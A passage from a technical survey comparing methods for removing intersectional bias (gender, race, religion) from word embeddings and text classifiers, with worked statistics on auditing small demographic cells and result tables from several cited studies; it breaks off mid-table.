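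| | Untreated | Religion, then race, then gender | Race, then religion, then gender | SUM | MEAN | JoSEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.656 | 0.654 | 0.598 | 0.657 | 0.703 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.888 | 0.929 | 0.870 | 0.872 | 0.914 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.937 | 0.868 | 0.900 | 0.862 | 0.917 |
| Total | 2.374 | 2.481 | 2.451 | 2.368 | 2.391 | 2.534 |

Religion and race each improve much more when treated first. When race follows religion, its score is 0.888, slightly worse than the untreated 0.892, so the race pass achieved nothing. The researchers tried all six orders and published the best results. Both published orders end with gender, so the table doesn't show what happens when gender goes first.

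The measure averages over all the groups, and this weakness matters more than the small differences between methods. If "Muslim" is at a distance of 0.7 from "terrorist" and "Christian" is at 1.1, the score is 0.9, the same as if both were at 0.9. A method could raise the score by moving every group away from the stereotypes, without making the groups any more alike.

#### What JoSEC removes

JoSEC represents each attribute by the subspace spanned by its strongest bias directions. To find one direction that the attributes share, it computes the unit vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the subspaces, which is the first principal component of the pooled bias directions.

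In the worked example, with one direction each for gender and race, JoSEC would remove the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), leaving √((1 − c)/2) of each difference, or 0.45 when c = 0.6. Stacking would remove both differences completely. JoSEC removes fewer directions than stacking, which could preserve more useful content, but it can't equalise even the marginal groups unless the gender and race directions coincide.

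JoSEC is also very different from projection over cells. Cheng, Kim and Liu define intersectional bias as bias that does not overlap with the biases of the constituent identities. Their example is "hair weaves", a phrase stereotypically associated with Black women but not with women or Black people in general. Yet JoSEC searches for this bias where the gender and race subspaces meet. In the three-number example, the interaction is at right angles to both gender and race, so JoSEC would never choose it.

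The paper's plot of the gender and race subspaces as two planes that meet in a line is weak evidence for its approach, because any two different planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space meet in a line, whatever the data. Better evidence comes from a comparison with a subspace built from first names typical of each combination of race and gender, such as "Aisha" for African American women. JoSEC's direction was closer to that subspace than the gender or race subspace was, although most of the similarities were close to zero.

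SUM and MEAN are also weaker baselines than they seem. A sum and an average point in the same direction, so the two methods would give identical results if the researchers had rescaled both vectors to length 1. The results differ, so they probably did not. Under the paper's formula, adding three unit vectors at right angles removes three times the intended component, which reverses it and doubles its size, while averaging them removes only a third. This scaling alone could account for the poor results, which Cheng, Kim and Liu take as a sign that biases are nonlinearly correlated.

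#### Intersectional bias and later tasks

A separate test measured how strongly each of the six combinations of race and gender was associated with stereotypes about that group. JoSEC scored best, ahead of a version of hard debiasing that built its subspace from first names. SUM and MEAN did worse than no treatment. The version with first names is the closest to joint debiasing in the experiment, but its lower score is only weak evidence against crossing. It relied on short lists of names (12 for African American women), and the score again averages over groups instead of comparing them.

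The effect on later tasks was small. In three standard tasks that label words or phrases in a sentence, no method changed the F1 score by more than 0.02. Cheng, Kim and Liu then used the embeddings to classify comments as toxic or not. They added up how far each group's error rates were from the overall rates, so a lower total is better.

| Change in bias | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
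| Untreated level | 1.27 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Sequential | −0.04 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| Names for each combination | −0.05 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| SUM | 0.00 | +0.04 | −0.01 |
| MEAN | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| JoSEC | −0.05 | +0.02 | +0.02 |

None of the methods changed the bias for any attribute by more than 0.05, and JoSEC slightly increased it for race and religion. The paper concludes that bias measured in embeddings does not reliably predict bias in a task that uses them. This is a good reason not to choose an order or a method by cosine distances alone.

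### When biases are correlated

In *Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP*, Cheng, Ge and Liu (2022) studied the order effect more closely on the same kind of embeddings. They also tested what they call "joint" debiasing, which removes the bias directions of all the attributes at once. It forms no cells, so it is a kind of stacked debiasing. The table uses the same cosine distances, where higher is better.

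| Attribute measured | Untreated | Treated alone | After gender | After race | After religion | All three stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.695 | – | 0.654 | 0.654 | 0.794 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.892 | – | 0.889 | 0.880 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.937 | 0.865 | 0.865 | – | 0.930 |

Debiasing for race alone raises the race score from 0.892 to 0.925, but debiasing for race after gender leaves it at 0.892. The other attributes show the same pattern. The researchers also used the embeddings to complete analogies of the form "man is to X as woman is to Y". After debiasing for gender alone, each of the top five answers used the same word for men and women. After debiasing for religion and then gender, one of the top five gave "chairman" for men and "secretary" for women.

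Cheng, Ge and Liu interpret this as biases interacting, but I would expect overlapping directions to produce a different pattern. Treating gender hardly changes the score for race (0.894), which suggests that the two directions barely overlap, so exact projection should leave little residual in either order. The loss is also almost the same whichever attribute goes first. Religion, for example, scores 0.865 whether gender or race is treated first. A more likely cause is something every pass has in common, such as rescaling or the step that moves the defining words.

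Stacking does better than any sequence on gender and religion. Its total of 2.604 is also higher than JoSEC's 2.534, and the comparison seems fair because the untreated scores in the two papers are identical. The JoSEC paper has no stacked baseline, only SUM and MEAN. However, stacking all three attributes lowered the score for race below its untreated level, though the drop was not statistically significant. The score for gender is 0.695 when only gender's directions are removed and 0.790 when religion's are removed as well, yet removing religion's directions alone leaves it close to its untreated level, at 0.624. Exact projection gives no obvious reason for the jump to 0.790, so the scores may partly reflect something other than bias.

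The study also trained toxicity classifiers on 403,957 online comments, with limits on how far each group's error rates could stray. Limits for gender alone reduced total measured bias from 117.5 to 79.9, and limits for race alone reduced it to 82.3. Here, treating one attribute usually reduced bias for the others too. Limits for religion alone reduced the total to 104.2 but slightly increased bias for gender and race.

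With limits for all three attributes, the total was 30.7, a modest improvement on the 32.8 to 37.4 from treating two. These totals use a different measure from the one used for treating a single attribute. It compares each group with others of the same attribute instead of with everybody, and the paper gives no untreated figure for it. The large apparent gain over treating one attribute is therefore not evidence that treating all three works better.

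Equalising attributes one by one also did not equalise their combinations. Even with limits for all three attributes, comments about Black men or white men had higher false positive rates than comments about men, Black people or white people in general. This may be partly because comments mentioning both race and gender were more often toxic in the training data.

### Four ways to run INLP

In the Utrecht University master's thesis *Study on Iterative Nullspace Projection Debiasing of Multiple Attributes of Word Embeddings*, Zhang (2022) compared sequential and crossed treatment directly, using INLP to remove gender (two values) and race (three values). The four strategies were gender then race, race then gender, both at once with separate groups for each attribute, and both at once with crossed groups.

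Zhang judged the results by how well INLP's classifiers performed, by performance on a later task, and by the Word Embedding Association Test, which measures how strongly words for different groups are associated with stereotypes. The two simultaneous strategies tended to give moderate results, while the sequential ones tended to give either extremely good or poor results, depending on the order.

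This is the clearest report of an order effect, and it involves directions from classifiers, for which theory allows such an effect. But gender should stay hidden from linear classifiers during a later race pass, which can continue until race is hidden too. If both passes ran to completion, the poor results would have to come from the association test, the later task or people outside the training data. If a user stops INLP after a set number of rounds, linear classifiers may still detect the second attribute because it needed more rounds. Both simultaneous strategies gave moderate results, so they are the safer choice for someone who can't test every order, but the finding gives no reason to prefer crossed groups over separate ones.

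### An order effect that did not appear

In a later study of language models, *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure*, Shao, Ziser and colleagues (2025) found that order made little practical difference when they removed an attribute such as gender from embeddings of texts in several languages. Their method makes a series of passes, each over a chosen subset of the languages. Each pass measures how the embeddings left by the earlier passes covary with the attribute, then removes the directions of strongest covariance.

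Shao and colleagues compared two orders of projection. One debiases all the languages together and then each separately, while the other does the reverse. Both reduced bias about equally well. They note that projections generally give different results in different orders, and suggest that the main bias directions here are stable enough that the order does not matter.

The algebra suggests a stronger explanation, that both orders must give the same result if each pass removes all the directions it finds. Each pass re-estimates its directions from covariances, just as re-estimated projection does with means, and the covariance for all languages together is the sum of the covariances for the separate languages. Once the separate passes have removed every language's directions, the pass over all languages has no directions left to remove.

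Shao and colleagues' result does not contradict Zhang's, because they varied the order of languages while removing one attribute, rather than the order of removing gender and race. They also derived their directions from covariances rather than classifiers. Both studies fit the theory that order matters when a method departs from exact re-estimated projection.

The multilingual experiments are more informative about which groups to treat. One comparison pooled all the languages and removed gender in a single pass. The table gives the gap in true positive rates between men and women, in percentage points, when a classifier predicts professions from biographies using Llama 3.1 8B embeddings.

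| | Untreated | Languages pooled | Series of passes | That language only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13.7 | 12.6 | 13.2 | 13.0 |
| German | 26.8 | 27.1 | 22.2 | 21.6 |
| French | 25.0 | 24.6 | 21.3 | 19.3 |

Pooling the languages barely changed the gaps for German and French, while separate passes for each language reduced them by 4 to 6 points. Shao and colleagues explain that a single pooled direction need not match the gender direction within any one language. Removing gender overall instead of within each race has the same weakness. However, separate passes did not help German with embeddings from Mistral 7B, where the gap was 23.3 untreated and stayed between 23.3 and 23.7 under all three treatments.

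## What many small groups cost

An audit by cell needs a rate for every cell, and joint debiasing needs a mean for every cell, but some cells are too small to estimate either reliably. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, count the people in Adult, a set of US census records that fairness researchers often use. The smaller gender group has 9,216 people. The smallest cell has 963 people when gender is crossed with nationality (US or other), and 5 when race is added.

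### How many people an audit needs

If an auditor measures a rate r on n people, the 95% confidence interval extends about

1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n)

on either side of it. At a rate of 50%, a margin of 5 percentage points requires n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 385 people. A cell that makes up 1% of the population reaches that number only in a random sample of about 38,500. A true positive rate needs a larger sample because only qualified people count. If half of the cell is qualified, the sample has to be about 77,000.

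Even with 385 people per cell, comparisons are fairly rough, because the margin of error for the difference between two cells is 7 points. An auditor can save effort by deliberately recruiting 385 people from each cell, or 6,160 people for 16 cells, but must first find out everyone's attributes.

### Gaps that arise by chance

Noise also inflates the worst-case gap, because the gap compares the highest and lowest of many noisy rates. Suppose there are 20 cells, each with a true rate of 50%, and the auditor measures 100 people in each. Each measured rate then has a standard error of 5 points. The highest and lowest of 20 independent normal values are expected to be 3.73 standard errors apart, so the auditor should expect a gap of about 19 points even though the true gap is zero.

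| Number of groups | Expected gap, 100 people in each | Expected gap, 400 people in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 4 | 10 points | 10 points |
| 20 | 19 points | 42 points |
| 100 | 25 points | nearly 100 points |

The last column shows what happens when an auditor divides the same 400 people into smaller cells. With 100 cells of four people, software that selects at random will almost certainly select everybody in one cell and nobody in another. A larger gap between cells than between men and women therefore doesn't by itself show that a system treats combinations of attributes worse. For the same reason, a debiasing method that removed every true difference would still appear to leave a gap of 19 points on a test set with 20 cells of 100 people.

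Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six common ways of summarising differences between groups, including the worst-case gap and the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest. They simulated 5,000 people divided into between 5 and 150 groups, and all six measures overstated the true differences. They warn that an exaggerated measure can lead a company to debias a model that didn't need it, making the model somewhat less accurate for everyone.

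For one of the six, the variance of the rates across groups, the size of the error has a simple formula:

expected variance = true variance + average squared standard error.

Lum and colleagues therefore subtract the average squared standard error from the variance of the rates, and replace any negative result with zero. If the rates of cells with 100 people have a standard deviation of 7 points, their variance is 0.0049. Subtracting a squared standard error of 0.05² = 0.0025 leaves 0.0024, or a standard deviation of 4.9 points.

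A confidence interval computed with the bootstrap, a common method, needs a second correction. The bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the people already measured and recalculates the result. Each redraw adds chance variation to what is already in the data, so the amount to subtract roughly doubles. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true variance in 1,000 simulations with 100 groups.

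| | No correction | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal rates | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal rates | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal rates | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal rates | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The groups had 50 people on average, and when all their true rates were equal the ordinary interval never contained the right answer.

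The correction also changed the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict income from the Adult records and compared its performance across 40 combinations of race and age. The uncorrected intervals for the true positive rate indicated a clear disparity, while the corrected ones included zero. The corrected result is weak evidence of equal treatment, because the smallest age group and the smallest racial group each made up less than 1% of the test data.

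The method corrects the variance but not the worst-case gap. An auditor can test the gap by shuffling the cell labels many times, recalculating the gap after each shuffle, and checking whether the real gap is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones.

### Estimating a direction from few people

Projection removes the difference between the *estimated* group means, which may point in a very different direction from the true difference. For example, the true means of two groups might be 2 apart in a 768-dimensional embedding, with each dimension varying independently within each group with a standard deviation of 1. The difference is estimated from 50 people per group.

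1. Each number in a group's estimated mean has an error variance of 1/50, so each number in the difference between the means has an error variance of 2/50.
2. Over 768 numbers, the squared length of the error averages 768 × 2/50 = 30.7. Its length is about 5.5, nearly three times the true difference.
3. In so many dimensions, a random error is almost at right angles to the true difference. By Pythagoras, the estimated difference has a squared length of about 4 + 30.7 = 34.7, and only 4/34.7, or 11.5%, of that comes from the true difference.
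4. Projection removes the part of the true difference that lies along the estimated direction. The share that remains is √(1 − 0.115), or 94%.

For p dimensions, n people per group and a true difference of length L, the remaining share is approximately

√(2p / (2p + nL²)).

The last column below gives the highest accuracy a linear classifier can reach at telling the groups apart after the projection, assuming the groups are equally common and normally distributed. Before the projection, this accuracy is 84%.

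| People per group | Difference left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 94% | 83% |
| 500 | 66% | 75% |
| 5,000 | 27% | 61% |
| 50,000 | 9% | 53% |

An auditor who tests the projection on the people used to fit it will not notice any of this, because the projection makes their group means exactly equal, as in He and colleagues' test of LEACE.

The figures depend heavily on how the embeddings vary, and real embeddings usually vary much more in some directions than in others. If only 50 directions had unit noise and the rest had almost none, 50 people per group would leave 58% of the difference instead of 94%. When groups differ in size, the smaller one contributes most of the error, so raising one group from 50 people to 5,000 while the other stays at 50 only reduces the remaining share from 94% to 89%.

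Joint projection therefore works worst for the smallest cells. For example, it might be fitted on 480 white men, 480 white women, 20 Black men and 20 Black women. The cell means are those of the three-number example, with another 765 numbers of pure noise added and unit noise throughout. In that example, the gender difference among white people is at right angles to the one among Black people, so data from the large cells can't help the small ones. By the formula, 53% of the gender difference would remain among white people and 95% among Black people, so in this case joint projection would barely protect the groups that crossing the attributes was meant to add.

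#### Why noisy directions remove useful content

Removing a direction reduces the embedding by one dimension, even if that direction is mostly error. Removing m random directions from a 768-dimensional embedding removes, on average, m/768 of the squared length of any other direction, including one that a task needs. For three directions, the loss is about 0.4%, which hardly matters. Crossing attributes into 100 cells gives 99 directions, and if most of them are noise, the loss is about 13%.

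The loss can be greater because the errors are not spread evenly. A sample mean is least accurate in the directions where people vary most, and these directions often carry useful content. If half of a population are nurses, about a third of random 10-person cells will contain at least seven nurses or at most three. The estimated mean of such a cell differs from the others partly along the "nurse" direction, so projection removes some information about profession as though it were about race and gender.

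### Pooling across cells

One remedy is to let a small cell borrow information from the others. A simple version is the empirical Bayes estimator, one of several methods compared by Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. It moves each cell's measured rate towards the average of the cells:

estimate = average + w × (measured rate − average), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

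Here σ is the standard error of the cell's rate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across cells, which the method estimates from the data. Suppose the average is 50%, τ is 5 points and a cell has a measured rate of 30%. With 25 people in the cell, σ is about 10 points, w is 0.2 and the estimate is 46%. With 400 people, σ is about 2.5 points, w is 0.8 and the estimate is 34%.

Pooling makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it can hide a serious problem in one cell. If the small cell's true rate is 30%, the auditor will report 46%.

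Foulds and colleagues use a hierarchical model that pulls each cell's estimated rate towards a better target, the rate predicted by adding separate effects for each attribute on the log-odds scale. The model lets cells depart from this prediction through interactions between attributes, and it estimates from the data how large those interactions tend to be. The estimate for a small cell stays close to the additive prediction, while the estimate for a large cell can reflect mostly its own data. Because the model assumes that interactions are of a typical size, it will underestimate an unusually large one in a small cell.

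The researchers tested this by estimating differential fairness (ε) from 1% of the data and comparing the results with a consensus estimate from the full data, since the true values are unknown. The figures are average errors for a model that predicts income and for COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

| Method | Income | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 2.105 | 0.541 |
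| Counts plus a small constant | 0.740 | 0.485 |
| Separate effects only (Bayesian) | 0.572 | 0.208 |
| Hierarchical model | 0.341 | 0.393 |

With an error of 2.1 in ε, the ratio between two cells' rates is off by a factor of about eight. The hierarchical model reduces that to a factor of 1.4. On the reoffending data, however, the model without interactions did better, so including interactions is not always worth the extra noise when data are this scarce.

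Herlihy and colleagues use a regression with an indicator for every cell, an indicator for every value of each attribute, and other facts about the cell, such as its members' average number of hospital visits. A penalty on large coefficients controls how much the estimates are pooled across cells. The regression returns each cell's own measured rate, interactions included, when there is no penalty, and the same rate for all cells when the penalty is very large. They choose the penalty by testing how well each setting predicts held-out data.

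Herlihy and colleagues tested pooling on samples of 5,000 hospital patients with diabetes, divided by race, age and gender into 32 cells. One sample had 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, but only 6 of those were Hispanic. Eight of its cells had fewer than 10 patients. Pooling made the estimates considerably more accurate, especially for cells of 25 people or fewer. The confidence intervals became up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. That is a modest gain, about what 50% more patients would give. Empirical Bayes estimated the rates about as accurately, but Herlihy and colleagues know of no standard way to get confidence intervals for it.

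#### Testing for an interaction

The same approach can test whether the cells differ by more than separate effects would predict. Herlihy and colleagues fit one regression with separate effects and another that adds interactions, then check whether the second fits significantly better.

They applied the test to speech recognition systems from Google, IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple, using 4,282 recordings. When they treated each recording as independent, they found an interaction between race and gender in the error rates (p < 0.001). But the recordings came from only 105 speakers. After averaging each speaker's recordings, they found clear separate effects of race and gender but no significant interaction. They concluded that the data can't show whether one exists. The number of different people is the relevant count for the sample sizes in this section, and a dataset with thousands of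 recordings or photographs may contain far fewer people.

The test can also err in the other direction. In one simulation, the results depended only on patients' number of diagnoses, yet the test reported an interaction between age and race.

Pooling could also help with projection, although both papers use it only for rates and similar measures. One could move each cell's mean embedding towards its additive prediction before computing the directions. Moving the means all the way would give stacked debiasing, leaving them unchanged would give joint debiasing, and moving them partway would give a compromise between the two.

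### Generating data for small cells

Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Intersectional Fairness by Leveraging Hierarchical Group Structure*, create extra training examples from a cell's *parent groups*, each of which drops one of the cell's attributes. In a dataset of tweets, the cell for African American men under 45 has 3,277 examples. Its parents are African American men, men under 45, and African Americans under 45.

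The method makes each new example from a weighted sum of the embeddings of real examples, one from each parent, all with the same task label. It learns weights that make the new examples resemble both the cell and its parents. All cells share the same weights because most have too little data to fit separate weights. A classifier then trains on the real and generated examples, with equal numbers from every cell.

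The table gives false positive rates, so lower is better. The two tasks were detecting hate speech in tweets and predicting anxiety from text.

| | Worst-off cell | Best-off cell | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, ordinary training | 46% | 18% | 81% |
| Hate speech, with generated data | 36% | 6% | 81% |
| Anxiety, ordinary training | 51% | 25% | 63% |
| Anxiety, with generated data | 35% | 13% | 60% |

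The best and worst group results both improved on both tasks, so there was no levelling down. On hate speech, the worst-case gap alone would not have shown this improvement, because the gap rose from 28 to 30 points.

Using the parent groups seems to account for little of the benefit. When the researchers generated examples for a cell from groups that shared no members with it, the combined unfairness score was 0.29 on hate speech, compared with 0.27 using the real parents and 0.46 with ordinary training. On anxiety, the scores were 0.40, 0.39 and 0.52. The real parents had a clearer advantage on celebrity photographs once the researchers crossed more attributes.

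Combining parent groups also cannot reproduce a pure interaction. In the three-number example, the parent groups of Black women are women, with a mean of (−1, 0, 0), and Black people, with a mean of (0, −1, 0). Both third numbers are 0, so no weighting of the two means gives 1, the actual third number for Black women. The generated examples can add variety to a small group, but they would dilute whatever is specific to it. The method also relies on accurate labels for every protected attribute, and Maheshwari and colleagues warn that wrong or missing labels could lead a model to harm the people concerned.

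Synthetic data can be used for testing as well as training. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) requires at least 100 real test records per cell, so its table for the Adult data is very sparse. Estimates from synthetic test data had much lower error than estimates from the real test records alone, even among cells with enough real records.

### Minimum sizes

Many auditors leave out small cells, as Local Law 144 allows, or merge them. Auditors who merge cells assume that the system treats those cells alike. Foulds and colleagues merged Native Americans into "other" in the census data, and Asian and Native American defendants into "other" in the COMPAS data. They acknowledge that keeping the groups separate would probably have made their method look more useful.

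A fixed minimum also doesn't account for how the number of people needed depends on the selection rate. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a statistical test that compares a cell's selection rate with everyone else's. If at least 30 people were selected and at least 30 rejected, both inside and outside the cell, the test uses the usual normal approximation. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all possible rates as equally likely.

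Suppose software selects half of all applicants but rejects all 10 people in one cell. The Bayesian 95% interval for that cell's selection rate is about 0.2% to 28%, which excludes 50%, so 10 people are enough to detect the disparity. If the software instead rejects 90% of all applicants, the test can't detect a disadvantage in a cell of fewer than 35 people, even if all of them are rejected. A fixed minimum of 30 people per cell would therefore skip the 10-person cell in the first case and allow cells in the second that are too small for the test to find a disadvantage.

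The test uses data only from the cell being tested, so it requires no assumptions about interactions, but it can't detect moderate unfairness in a small cell. An auditor who runs it at the 5% level on 40 fairly treated cells should expect about two false alarms, and would need a stricter level to avoid them. Ferrara and colleagues found that crossing just two attributes in standard datasets can produce apparent unfairness that is not statistically significant.

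### Testing for average harm

*Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) proves that the number of people needed to test the largest gap grows in proportion to the number of cells. Suppose the cells are equally common and an auditor wants to know whether any cell's rate is 10 points from the average, with at most a 5% chance of error. The bound requires at least 415 people for 16 cells and about 26,600 for 1,024. An auditor can use fewer people by asking a less demanding question.

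One proposed test measures the average gap over the worst-treated share of cells, such as the worst 10%. It is called a conditional value-at-risk test, after the finance term for the average loss in the worst cases. The number of people needed grows at most with the square root of the number of cells, as long as the gap the auditor wants to detect isn't too small. Going from 16 cells to 1,024 would then multiply the sample by at most 8, compared with 64 if it grew in proportion to the number of cells.

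The test can do this because it uses pairs of people from the same cell instead of estimating each cell's rate. If every cell has a selection rate of 50%, both members of a pair are selected 25% of the time. In the hiring example, where cells have rates of 100% or 0%, both are selected 50% of the time. The difference is the variance of the cells' rates, the quantity that Lum and colleagues correct, and two people from a cell are enough to contribute to estimating it. If the auditor can choose which cells to draw people from and no cell is too common, the number of people needed doesn't depend on the number of cells.

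The method allows interactions of any form, but it needs the harm to be widespread. If one cell out of 100 is 30 points from the average and the others are very close to it, the average gap over the worst 10 cells is about 3 points. An auditor testing for an average gap of 10 points would pass the system. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that passing their test does not rule out a large gap for some cell. If a system fails, some cell has a gap at least as large as the average, but the test does not identify which one.

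### Collecting and protecting the labels

Joint debiasing needs every protected attribute for the same person. If a survey asks about three attributes, and 80% of people answer each question independently of the others, only about 51% answer all three. Data for stacked debiasing is easier to get because the method uses each attribute's group means separately. Gender labels could come from one dataset and race labels from another, provided that the people in both are similar. This practical advantage is unrelated to how much bias stacking removes.

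Combining attributes also makes people easier to identify. Lum and colleagues point out that many groups defined by race and ten-year age band in the Adult data contain only one person. Publishing the selection rate for such a group reveals whether that person was selected. Gohar and Cheng describe a line of research that avoids using protected attributes, partly because of privacy laws. Some of these methods avoid collecting labels, but they then face the problem of approximating group membership from correlated information.

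Errors in inferred labels multiply when attributes are crossed. Suppose two independent attributes each have a 10% minority, and software infers each attribute correctly for 90% of people.

- On one attribute, the software labels 18% of people as belonging to the minority: 9% correctly and 9% wrongly. Half of the labels are right.
- On both attributes together, it places 0.18 × 0.18 = 3.24% of people in the cell for both minorities. Only 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81% of people really belong there and have the right labels, so a quarter of the labels are right.

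If the true selection rate is 30% in that cell and 50% for everyone else, the auditor will measure 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 50% = 45% for the cell, so the 20-point gap will appear to be about 5 points. With a third attribute of the same kind, only one label in eight would be right.

Wrong labels weaken debiasing too. The formula for noisy directions multiplies the number of people by the squared length of the difference between two group means. If wrong labels shrink that difference to a quarter of its length without changing its direction, the user needs 16 times as many people for the same result.

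The errors are unlikely to be independent in practice. An auditor who used the IBM product from *Gender Shades* to infer gender from photographs would count about a third of darker-skinned women as men, and the labels would be least reliable for the group treated worst.

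## Comparisons in text classification

In 2021, Subramanian and colleagues made the first direct comparison of separate and crossed groups for debiasing text classifiers. They tested an extended form of INLP and a form of constrained training. They ran each method with the marginal groups, with the cells, and with all overlapping ("gerrymandering") groups, which include both the marginal groups and the cells.

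### Extending INLP to several attributes

For one attribute, INLP trains a linear classifier, projects its direction out of the embeddings and repeats. For several attributes, Subramanian and colleagues train a set of classifiers in each round and keep only the part of the embedding that none of them uses. If W¹ to Wᵏ are the classifiers' weights and N(W) is the null space of W, that part is

N(W¹) ∩ N(W²) ∩ … ∩ N(Wᵏ) = N(W¹, W², …, Wᵏ stacked into one matrix).

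The two sides are equal because an embedding scores zero on every classifier exactly when the stacked matrix maps it to zero. The classifiers can train in parallel because their directions don't have to be at right angles.

The difficulty is the number of classifiers, one for each group. Four attributes with two values each give 80 overlapping groups, and one round removes up to 76 dimensions. The limit is 76 rather than 80 because the two classifiers for each attribute, such as those for women and for men, are mirror images and share a direction. At that rate, an embedding of 300 numbers would have nothing left after four rounds, and in the experiment performance did collapse after four rounds. Projection based on group means would not have this problem, since the means of all 80 groups differ along at most 15 directions, a limit that doesn't apply to separately trained classifiers.

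To remedy this, the researchers remove one direction per round, the principal component of the stacked weights, along which the classifiers' weights are largest overall. They then train new classifiers on the result. A 300-dimensional embedding now allows 300 rounds, and the user can stop at any of them.

When a method removes only one direction at a time, the choice of groups determines which direction it removes first. In the earlier three-number example, g = −1 for women and r = −1 for Black people. Membership of the cell for Black women equals ¼(1 − g − r + gr), so a least-squares classifier for that cell puts equal weight on gender, race and their interaction. Membership of the group of all women equals ½(1 − g), which involves only gender. Summing the squared weights over each family gives these proportions.

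| Groups used | Gender | Race | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attributes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cells | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All overlapping groups | 3 | 3 | 1 |

With four attributes and all overlapping groups, an interaction's weight falls by a factor of three for each attribute added to it, so a single attribute has 27 times the weight of the four-way interaction. The logistic regressions in the experiment would follow this pattern only roughly.

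### Constrained training

The *bias-constrained model* leaves the embedding method alone and puts limits on the classifier during training. For every group,

γ × |group's true positive rate − overall true positive rate| ≤ ν,

where ν is the largest deviation the user allows. The weight γ is either 1 or the group's size divided by its number of positive examples, which sets a tighter limit for groups with few positives. Training alternates between two steps. One adjusts the model to reduce its errors plus a penalty for each broken limit, and the other raises the penalty wherever a limit is still broken. The method requires training the model again, whereas INLP works on embeddings from a finished model.

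### The data and the measures

The hate speech data come from Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech*. They inferred Twitter users' gender, race and age by running profile photographs through Face++, and took the country from the profile's location. They avoided inferring anything from the tweets, because defining groups by their writing might by itself cause results to differ between them.

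Face++ agreed with human annotators on gender for 94% of 50 English-language users, on race for 90% and on age for 86%. If the errors are independent, all three labels are right for about 73% of people. The labels may be less accurate for darker-skinned women, the group on which Face++ did worst in *Gender Shades*.

Subramanian and colleagues kept the tweets with all four labels, about 23,000 for training and 5,000 each for development and testing. Their classifier was a biGRU, a type of recurrent neural network that was already dated in 2021.

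Their other task was to tell nurses from surgeons using short online biographies, which they represented with BERT embeddings. The protected attributes were gender and whether the person's country is wealthy. The researchers inferred the country from places and institutions mentioned in the biography, and a manual check of over 200 cases found this 93% accurate. They chose the two occupations for their strong stereotypes: 90% of the surgeons are men, 87% of the nurses are women, and 97.5% of the nurses live in wealthy countries.

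For each overlapping group, the researchers measured how far its true positive rate was from the overall rate. The *average violation* is the mean of these distances, and the *maximum violation* is the largest. In the hiring example from the start, the distance is 0 for the four marginal groups and 0.5 for the four cells, so the average violation is 0.25 and the maximum is 0.5. With four attributes, 72 of the 80 groups combine two or more attributes, so the average mostly reflects crossed groups.

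### Results on hate speech

Every method has settings that trade accuracy for fairness. The researchers picked the setting with the lowest average violation among those that lowered the F1 score on the development data by at most 5% or 10%, then measured it on the test data.

| Hate speech | F1 (5%) | Maximum (5%) | Average (5%) | F1 (10%) | Maximum (10%) | Average (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
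| Untreated | 0.806 | 0.338 | 0.102 | 0.806 | 0.338 | 0.102 |
| INLP, separate attributes | 0.763 | 0.333 | 0.079 | 0.732 | 0.242 | 0.076 |
| INLP, cells | 0.785 | 0.312 | 0.083 | 0.736 | 0.258 | 0.064 |
| INLP, all overlapping groups | 0.778 | 0.453 | 0.086 | 0.737 | 0.199 | 0.054 |
| Constrained, separate attributes | 0.777 | 0.230 | 0.048 | 0.724 | 0.274 | 0.031 |
| Constrained, cells | 0.772 | 0.254 | 0.063 | 0.746 | 0.172 | 0.043 |
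| Constrained, all overlapping groups | 0.759 | 0.135 | 0.059 | 0.715 | 0.150 | 0.047 |

At the 10% trade-off, crossing the attributes clearly lowers INLP's average violation, from 0.076 with separate attributes to 0.064 with cells and 0.054 with all overlapping groups, while F1 scores are almost identical. At the 5% trade-off the order is reversed, although crossing gives somewhat higher F1 scores. This is probably because crossing gives INLP more directions to remove, and short runs don't remove enough of them. Someone who can accept only a small loss of accuracy would have no clear reason to cross the attributes.

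Constrained training has a lower average violation than INLP throughout, and its lowest averages come from training on separate attributes. Training on all overlapping groups instead cuts the maximum violation, which is that of the worst-off group, by more than 40% at both trade-offs. Subramanian and colleagues write that training on all overlapping groups gave both the lowest average and the lowest maximum, but their table supports only the claim about the maximum.

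### Results on nurses and surgeons

| Nurse or surgeon | F1 (5%) | Maximum (5%) | Average (5%) | F1 (10%) | Maximum (10%) | Average (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.955 | 0.350 | 0.100 | 0.955 | 0.350 | 0.100 |
| INLP, separate attributes | 0.949 | 0.291 | 0.087 | 0.949 | 0.291 | 0.087 |
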